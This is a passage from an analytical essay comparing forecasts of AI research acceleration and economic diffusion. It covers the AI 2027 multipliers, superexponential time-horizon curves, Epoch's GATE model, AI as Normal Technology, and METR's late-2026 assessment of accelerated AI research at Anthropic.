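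One commenter tried to defend high multipliers by arguing that an AI company with only 300 researchers, all mediocre and working at a hundredth of normal speed, would surely fall far behind OpenAI even with the same chips. Much better and faster researchers should therefore be able to pull far ahead. But Amdahl's law isn't symmetrical. If 10% of the work runs at a fixed speed, making the rest 100 times slower makes the whole job about 90 times slower, but making the rest 100 times faster makes the whole job only about 9 times faster. Slow researchers can delay a company almost without limit, but that tells us little about how much fast ones could speed it up.

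Computing power is the more serious constraint, because redefining a milestone does not add any. A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine argues that experiments limit progress more than coding does. Changes that help small models can hurt large ones, so companies have to test promising ideas at several sizes, which can take days or weeks. More coders would mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to run. The reviewer expects a superhuman coder to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, not 5.

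With those figures in the formula and the later multipliers unchanged, the takeoff lasts 12 to 18 months instead of ten. Changing the figures for the superhuman coder alone doesn't make the takeoff slow, so the reviewer's case for a slow takeoff also depends on doubts about the later multipliers.

The reviewer asks readers to choose between two companies with 1,000 human researchers each. One has six million leading chips for experiments and about 33,000 automated coders, and the other has five million chips and 200,000 coders. The reviewer would bet on the company with more chips. That may be right, but both companies have superhuman coders, so the comparison shows only that an extra million chips would help more than an extra 167,000 coders. The first 33,000 coders could still have made research five times as fast.

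Better evidence comes from what researchers say about chips. The review quotes Sholto Douglas, who had worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, as saying that ten times more computing power would probably have made that work about five times as fast. In an informal Twitter poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, with 185 votes, the median answer to much the same question was between 1.2 and 2 times. If Douglas is right, and if losing computing power slows research as much as gaining it speeds research up, then working 30 times as fast on the same chips makes research only about 2.8 times as fast, not 7, and the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher falls from 26 to about 10. Douglas was speaking off the cuff, but he was doing the kind of research in question, and many of the people polled probably weren't.

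Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that talent matters even when computing power is fixed. They cite the very high pay of top researchers and their survey, in which the best researchers got about six times as much progress from the same chips as median ones. Greenblatt agrees that this is the important question and thinks that better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. Both sides seem to accept that nothing in the human range suggests a ceiling, but the forecast assumes that greater skill keeps increasing progress at the same rate well beyond that range.

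### How quickly research gets harder

There is a separate dispute about the human-only years, over how much each extra unit of research achieves once the easier ideas have run out. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research effort to date doubles the value of an AI's work *r* times. If *r* is above 1 and AI does the research, each doubling of ability comes faster than the one before, at least until AI nears some limit.

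Their estimate of *r* comes from a short calculation. They suppose that AI matches the median researcher at a leading company after about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and matches the best researcher after five more human-only years. Between those two points, total research effort grows by half, or 0.58 doublings, and the value of the AI's work grows about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an *r* of about 4.

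The 19 human-only years follow from the same figures. The gap up to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so effort has to grow by 50% two more times, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34, an increase of about 19 years.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds is the main earlier work in this area, gave 2 as his best guess for *r* and later lowered it to 1.2. The table shows what these values would mean. The doublings column assumes that AI does all the research, chips are not in short supply, and *r* stays constant. The other two columns use the authors' formulas with their published multipliers unchanged.

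| *r* | Time for each doubling of ability, compared with the last | Human-only years from AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 19 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 71% | 89 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 89% | 520 | 8 |

The eight years are not Davidson's forecast, since his model measures progress differently. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he gave a 50% chance that fully automated research would fit three years of normal AI progress into one. But the table does show that *r* matters at least as much as the multipliers, which got most of the attention.

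The disagreement is mostly about what to count as progress. Davidson's estimates draw on how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities the old algorithms could never have reached. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for new abilities, but they think that isn't nearly enough. They also admit that these gains are harder to measure, so the part of *r* that makes their forecast fast has the least data behind it.

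Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch, think *r* is lower. Once the need for data and experiments is included, they think it is probably near or below 1, so an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Epoch built its own model, GATE, around economic automation instead.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The takeoff forecast starts with the superhuman coder, and the timelines forecast covers how AI reaches that level by 2027. Its simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. In March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

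Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Both gave a 10% chance to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the last, and the remaining probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant.

Under superexponential growth, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. The time for the first *n* is

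4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table leaves out the model's speedup from AI-assisted research and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon reached | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
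|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic's median requirement for a superhuman coder) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (Lifland's) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed by a factor of about 80 on how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. This would put their dates more than two years apart if doublings were steady, but only eight months apart on the superexponential curve. The starting point also has little effect on that curve, where an AI that began with a time horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes would reach ten working years only five months later.

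The forecast is very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction, Lifland's requirement would take 51 months, and with 15% it would take 28. The April version used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so the pace was preset, and a single number that nobody had measured largely determined the date.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect some acceleration. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 but only 3.5 months since 2024, though from few data points. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The Inference Magazine review argues in reply that companies had recently begun training models specifically for long tasks, which could explain one jump to a faster trend without implying that the trend will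 keep getting faster. Neither reason supports a reduction of 10% in particular, or one that stays the same at every task length.

A computational physicist who worked through the model's code in mid-2025 made the most detailed criticism of the curve. They showed that a different accelerating curve fitted METR's eleven data points about equally well but gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030 rather than an infinite one. The model's "exponential" option also accelerated, because the model separately sped up research as AI improved. Running that part of the model backwards implied that AI progress had become about 66% faster since 2022, but Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3% to 30%.

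The physicist also objected to the far end of the curve, where going from a thousand working years to ten thousand takes about five weeks. He asked what could improve an AI model so much in that time, when the supply of chips, data and researchers would barely have changed. The forecasters had also been sharing a graph of the superexponential trend that did not come from their own model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the graph did not represent a typical run, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and paid the critic a $500 bounty, but they kept the curve. They thought going from 100-year projects to 1,000-year ones would be much easier than going from one-day projects to ten-day ones, because an AI that can manage a century-long project presumably has most of the skills it needs for a longer one. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found the critic's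 alternative less plausible. Even without their curve, they said, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They also argued that an imperfect model was worth publishing when nobody had a better one, which is a good reason to publish but not evidence for the 10% figure.

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, adding uncertainty about the 10% and allowing the acceleration to begin later. A coding error found later had made the median about nine months too early. The revision also partly addresses the objection about starting points. Lifland and Jurkovic now write on their page that anyone who assumes a much shorter initial time horizon should also assume a lower chance that growth is already superexponential, because the argument for acceleration is stronger for long tasks.

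The AI Futures Project later argued that if some AI eventually outperforms humans at tasks of every length, the time-horizon trend must reach infinity in finite time. A reader objected that beating a human only requires a time horizon longer than any task one person could finish in a lifetime. METR's definition of time horizon also complicates the project's argument, as Lifland and Jurkovic had noted. METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so an AI could outperform humans at every length and still have a finite time horizon if it fails more often as tasks get longer.

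Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more concrete reason for acceleration. An AI that can reliably notice its mistakes and recover from them can keep going, so beyond some point a longer task is not much harder than a short one. The post argues that AI has already reached this point on software tasks whose results are easy to check, but that on many other kinds of task it still makes mistakes it struggles to recognise.

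## Adoption delays and ceilings in diffusion-led forecasts

The AI 2027 supplements estimate when a company will have built a superhuman coder or a superintelligence, but not how long hospitals, banks and ministries would then take to use it. Forecasters who expect slow change expect adoption to take up most of the time, so their dates depend on how long they assume it will take.

### The argument for decades

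The best-known version of the diffusion case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the distinction with law firms. Training the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading most firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and later adaptation.

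Each stage of adoption has its own limits on how fast it can go. Developers have to turn a model into a product, firms have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve the result. A better model does little to shorten the later stages. This argument resembles the Amdahl's-law objection to high research multipliers, but it applies to the whole economy instead of one laboratory.

The slides also show that use can lag far behind access. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old and the current ones are surely higher, but they show that counting users can greatly overstate how much work has changed.

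In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to defend their forecast of slow effects on jobs. They explained that the forecast does not cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and they want governments to invest in resilience.

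A day later, they and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task. Someone who holds the diffusion view can therefore accept rapid progress in what AI can do without expecting the economy to change much sooner.

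### Electric motors and computers

The estimate of decades comes largely from history. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about 80% around 1929. In a 1990 comparison of the dynamo and the computer, the economic historian Paul David traced much of the delay to owners who replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, instead of giving each machine its own motor.

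Computers also spread slowly. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. The share of American households with a computer rose from about 8% in 1984 to 51% in 2000.

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. On the simplest such curve, the factory figures imply about 30 years from 10% to 90% adoption, and the household figures imply slightly less.

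These measurements have an advantage over the guesses behind the research multipliers, but they are of other technologies. A factory had to buy and install each motor, whereas a software company can send an update to millions of users overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that retraining people and redesigning work took most of the time, not delivery. That is a good reason to expect some delay, but it isn't enough to determine whether the delay will be ten years or forty.

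The essay's argument rules out very short adoption delays more firmly than it supports any particular long one. The argument would still hold if adoption were half as fast. If adoption were ten times as fast, firms would have to redesign their work in about three years instead of thirty, which would be hard to reconcile with the premise that organisations change slowly.

### One capability, three delays

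A simple illustration shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that an AI able to do some common office job arrives at the start of 2028, when 1% of the firms that could use it do so. Adoption then follows the simplest S-shaped curve, the logistic. The odds of adoption are the share of firms that have adopted divided by the share that haven't. Going from 10% to 90% raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. If that takes *L* years, then after *t* years

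odds(*t*) = odds(0) × 81^(*t*/*L*)

With a 15-year delay, the odds start at 1/99 and by the start of 2035 grow 7.8-fold to about 0.079, equivalent to a share of 7%.

| Years from 10% to 90% | Share in 2035, starting from 1% | Share in 2035, starting from 10% | Year adoption reaches half, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 98% | 2033 |
| 15 | 7% | 46% | 2043 |
| 30 | 3% | 24% | 2059 |

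The AI is identical in every row, so the chosen delay alone determines whether a government planning for 2035 would face an economy in which most firms use it or one in which hardly any do. A progress multiplier has the same effect in a takeoff forecast. The arrival date matters less. If the AI came two years earlier, adoption in 2035 on the 15-year curve would be 12% instead of 7%.

The starting level also matters a great deal, and it depends on what the forecaster counts. If a forecast starts from the American figures for 2024 and assumes a 15-year delay, use of the same technology could rise over seven years from 40% to 84% when measured by adults, but only from 2% to 14% when measured by working hours.

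An early target year hides the disagreement about delays. Even on the five-year curve, adoption rises from 1% to only about 5.5% by the start of 2030, so scenarios for that year would show little adoption whichever delay their author expected.

### How GATE turns investment into automation

Some economists calculate the speed of automation from investment instead of assuming an adoption curve. Epoch does this in *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy that starts in 2025 with annual output of $110 trillion. By default it moves forward one year at a time.

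Each year, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computer chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner aims to give people the most valuable consumption over the long run, and in the basic version knows exactly how AI will develop.

Spending on chips and research increases *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If software becomes twice as efficient, existing chips provide twice as much effective compute. The planner uses effective compute either to train larger models, which can do more kinds of work, or to run more copies of existing ones.

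At the start, AI can do 10% of the tasks in the economy. Once training passes a threshold, each further tenfold increase in training adds the same number of percentage points to that share, until AI can do every task. Running copies of the AI act as digital workers and raise output, and the planner can invest part of the extra output in more chips and research, creating a feedback loop.

Several assumptions slow the loop down. Tasks complement each other, so the ones AI can't do hold back the rest. With the default settings and a fixed amount of ordinary capital, unlimited AI labour for a third of all tasks would raise output by about 50% if the displaced workers could not move to other tasks, and by about 95% if they could.

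Users of GATE must assume either that workers move instantly and at no cost, which is the default, or that they never move. Epoch acknowledges that this leaves out retraining and job searches, which are a large part of the diffusion view.

Buying chips quickly is also expensive. Under the default settings, adding 10% to the world's chip stock in a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. Epoch based the timescale on the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory, but it assumed the steepness of the cost curve.

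### The ceiling on better software

GATE also limits how efficient software can become. The default limit is 10,000 times the efficiency at the start of 2025, although one heading in the paper gives 100,000. Software improves more slowly as it approaches the limit. If *S* is its efficiency relative to 2025 and *S*max is the limit, its growth rate is

growth = growth without a limit × (1 − log *S* / log *S*max)

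At the default, a 100-fold improvement uses up half the distance on a logarithmic scale, so growth is half what it would otherwise be.

The limit on software gains also determines how much raw computing power must grow. Under the other default settings, and with the largest benefit the model allows from running AI longer on hard tasks, full automation needs a training run about 200 million times as large as the largest at the start, measured in effective compute. Software can supply at most a factor of 10,000, so raw computing power must supply at least a factor of about 20,000.

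| Limit on software efficiency | Growth left after a 100-fold improvement | Minimum increase in raw training compute for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (lowest in the paper's range) | None, because the limit comes first | 4 million-fold |
| 10,000 (default) | 50% | 20,000-fold |
| 10⁸ (highest in the range) | 75% | Twofold |
| 10¹² (Davidson's model) | 83% | None |

Epoch calls the limit highly speculative and gives three rough arguments for it. A theoretical calculation for image recognition suggests that training could use about 10 billion times less computing power. A comparison with the human brain, which Davidson used in his 2023 model, suggests a trillion times less. Finally, algorithms improved about 10,000-fold in the decade after 2014, and Epoch considers it more likely than not that they could do so again. The default limit follows this argument. But if another 10,000-fold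 improvement is more likely than not, the true limit is probably higher than the default.

Raising the limit makes software improve faster, so AI can automate more tasks with fewer chips and the economy speeds up sooner. The effect is smaller than it might appear from the table, because in the model, doubling spending on software research raises the growth rate of efficiency by only about 10%, while each tenfold improvement in efficiency roughly halves that rate.

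Suppose software is already 100 times as efficient as in 2025 and the world spends 1,000 times as much on software research, or $5 trillion a year. With the paper's default figures, efficiency would grow at about 21% a year with the default limit, 35% with Davidson's limit and 42% with no limit. All three rates are below the model's starting rate of 70%.

The model therefore can't produce a rapid takeoff through software alone, whatever the limit. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, acknowledge this in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They explain that the whole economy would have to grow by more than 1,000% a year for software to become thousands of times better in a year. This is because the model represents software research as spending. In the model, an AI company doesn't make faster progress when its digital researchers do far more work on the same budget, although that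 is how an intelligence explosion is supposed to begin.

Greenblatt made a similar complaint when he reviewed the model for Epoch. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He thought the assumptions in effect ignored superhuman performance, and he suspected that no change to the settings could correct this. The model's yearly time step is a smaller obstacle because users can rescale it. At the default, though, the ten-month takeoff calculated from the AI 2027 multipliers would fit between two updates.

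### Explosive growth without an adoption delay

GATE still forecasts fast growth. Potlogea and Ho found that on its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. In the model, growth may already exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they cite, expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

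Potlogea and Ho also combined three optional assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century.

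One reason is that the planner invests heavily very early. Its best plan for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, roughly fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Another reason is that GATE has no adoption delay, so once AI can do a task, the planner can use it wherever that is worthwhile, without waiting for purchasing approvals or court rulings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that Epoch had left out regulatory, legal and social frictions, and so had failed to model what people should most want to know about a world without a takeoff.

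An S-shaped adoption curve would add the missing delay, but the modeller would have to choose how long it lasts. This is why Potlogea and Ho worry about adding more brakes. The more brakes a modeller adds to make the results less extreme, the harder it is to tell whether the conclusion comes from the model or from the modeller's choices. Someone who speeds up a takeoff model until it matches their expectations has the same problem. Epoch AI tells users to treat GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's own forecasts.

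### Research that doesn't wait for customers

An obvious objection to the diffusion view is that an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies wouldn't require anyone else to adopt AI. The companies' staff built the tools, have strong reasons to use them, and don't need a regulator's permission to let an AI write code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a version in which the number of chips stays fixed and better software alone sustains the explosion. In that case, neither slow adoption nor slow chip production would prevent it.

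The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research at leading companies, including METR's measurements at Anthropic.

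Sceptics reply that research still depends on scarce chips for experiments. Very large training runs may also hit a physical limit, because chips must wait for data from one another. *GATE* cites an estimate that such delays could severely restrict runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, a limit the model leaves out. With the default limit on software, full automation needs a run of at least 10³⁰ operations, which is inside that range. With a software limit of 10⁸, about 10²⁶ operations would be enough. How much this bottleneck matters therefore depends on how far algorithms can improve, which is unknown.

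Institutions are another constraint. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition among the things that delay deployment however quickly the models improve. These delays are a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within months, but a weaker reason to doubt that a company could build superintelligence in that time, because most of them slow customers' adoption of the company's models. They would slow the research only if the company needed the customers' money or data to continue, or if a government stepped in.

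Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project and now works at Google DeepMind, thinks an intelligence explosion is possible but unlikely soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Patel put Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%.

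Erdil still doubts that software gains would keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude if the supply of chips and real-world data were fixed, but his timelines have shortened. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he had earlier expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, a less demanding milestone than full automation.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that either one justified serious planning. Erdil's median of 2040 could easily give a different impression. He gives a software-driven explosion a chance of up to one in five, but a single adoption curve with its midpoint in 2040 would leave out that fast path. Representing his view with GATE would also leave it out, because GATE cannot produce such an explosion.

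## How assumed speeds compare with measured speeds

The multipliers in *AI 2027* were guesses about systems that nobody had built. By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at leading companies for outsiders to try to measure how much it helped. These measurements could settle some arguments, but only if they measure the same quantity that the forecasts assumed.

### Labour, software and overall progress

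A claim that AI has made a company's research "twice as fast" is ambiguous. It may mean that each researcher gets twice as much done (labour uplift). It may mean that algorithms improve twice as fast, which the progress multiplier in *AI 2027* describes. Or it may mean that the abilities of finished models grow twice as fast, counting gains from both larger training runs and better software.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how far apart these can be. Suppose that software used to supply a share *s* of all progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Then

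overall speed-up = *s* × software speed-up + (1 − *s*)

For overall progress to double, software has to improve 3 times as fast if *s* is one-half, or 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour uplift has to be roughly the square of the software speed-up. Cotra rounds the software figure to 2 to 3, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10, though it could be much more or less.

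| Quantity | What becomes faster | Size if overall progress has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | The work of each researcher | About 10 |
| Software progress | The improvement of algorithms | 2.5 to 3 |
| Overall progress | The growth of models' abilities | 2 |

Anthropic's staff informally put their own uplift at about 12, close to Cotra's figure. This uplift is not a progress multiplier, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has already passed the multiplier of 10 that *AI 2027* gives for June 2027.

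Staff estimates are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to the small sample and framing of the report's staff survey, citing its own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. Measuring code output instead doesn't solve the problem. Kwa has argued that code output can rise a lot while what researchers achieve rises much less, because work other than coding still holds them back.

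### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR* (2026), describes the method. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

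METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

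That interval covers only one way to do the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Measured speed also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to maintain when internal models are included, so outsiders who track public releases may notice a change of pace months late.

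METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors helped in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 80% share means that AI makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. With METR's lowest and highest estimates of the acceleration, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.5 times.

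Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of it was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

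The estimate of 2 is still reasonable. METR saw far more than anyone else outside Anthropic, and the hidden evidence apparently supports its conclusion. But the estimate covers one company over one year, on tasks with clear answers and benchmarks that Anthropic's models are close to exhausting. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

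The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic, which had all the data, said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold, but because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

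### A year of revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of the change came from better modelling, and little from new evidence. The team had overestimated how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

The new model estimated when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It did this mainly by extending METR's trend in time horizons. METR (2026) warned in January that the result depended heavily on how quickly that trend would accelerate, and that there was little data on this. According to METR, changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

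| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the move in April. METR had updated its test, and newly measured models were still on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, based on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. With steady four-month doublings, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

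In August the team added a method that does not depend on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1, meaning the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is *U* now, the extra speed doubles every *D* months, and full automation requires an uplift of *F*, then

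months remaining = *D* × log₂((*F* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *U*, 5 months for *D* and 20 for *F*. With these values, the extra speed has to grow 19-fold. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

This is easier to check than a forecast based on an AI that can manage century-long projects, but the present uplift is still uncertain. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4. That figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from the company's surveys, give a date of May 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of the results from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. That figure and his usual doubling time of five months give a date of spring 2030. The two dates are about three years apart even without any disagreement about the future.

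The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, though the same few people chose the settings for each method.

Within three months, METR's assessment pointed to faster progress than these forecasts had predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August model distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup this year, by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

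Every author of the November update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down by much. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
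| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extension of staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which makes them conservative. But the methods aren't independent, because most use data from Anthropic, whose staff may overestimate their uplift. The earliest date comes from selecting the model's runs to fit METR's estimate. Few runs fit it under the August settings, so the filtered forecast depends on atypical ones. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date.

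The model made the observation very unlikely, so one of the two may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, and they were still working out why. But METR also said that an overall figure of 1.3 would not surprise it. With 80% of the acceleration due to AI, AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24, in line with what Greenblatt had expected. The evidence justifies a large change in the forecasts, but how large depends heavily on how much one trusts METR's reading of data that nobody else can see.

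### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. By July a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%, and in August the team put it at 70% to 90%. But in November the team announced that research acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

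The two results are compatible because the grade covers how far AI had come on many measures, while the November figure covers how fast one company's AI was improving at that moment. AI can be behind a forecast and still be improving faster than the forecast assumed.

The grade is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph that the team had mistakenly published. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories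 would have raised the February grade from about 65% to at least 75%.

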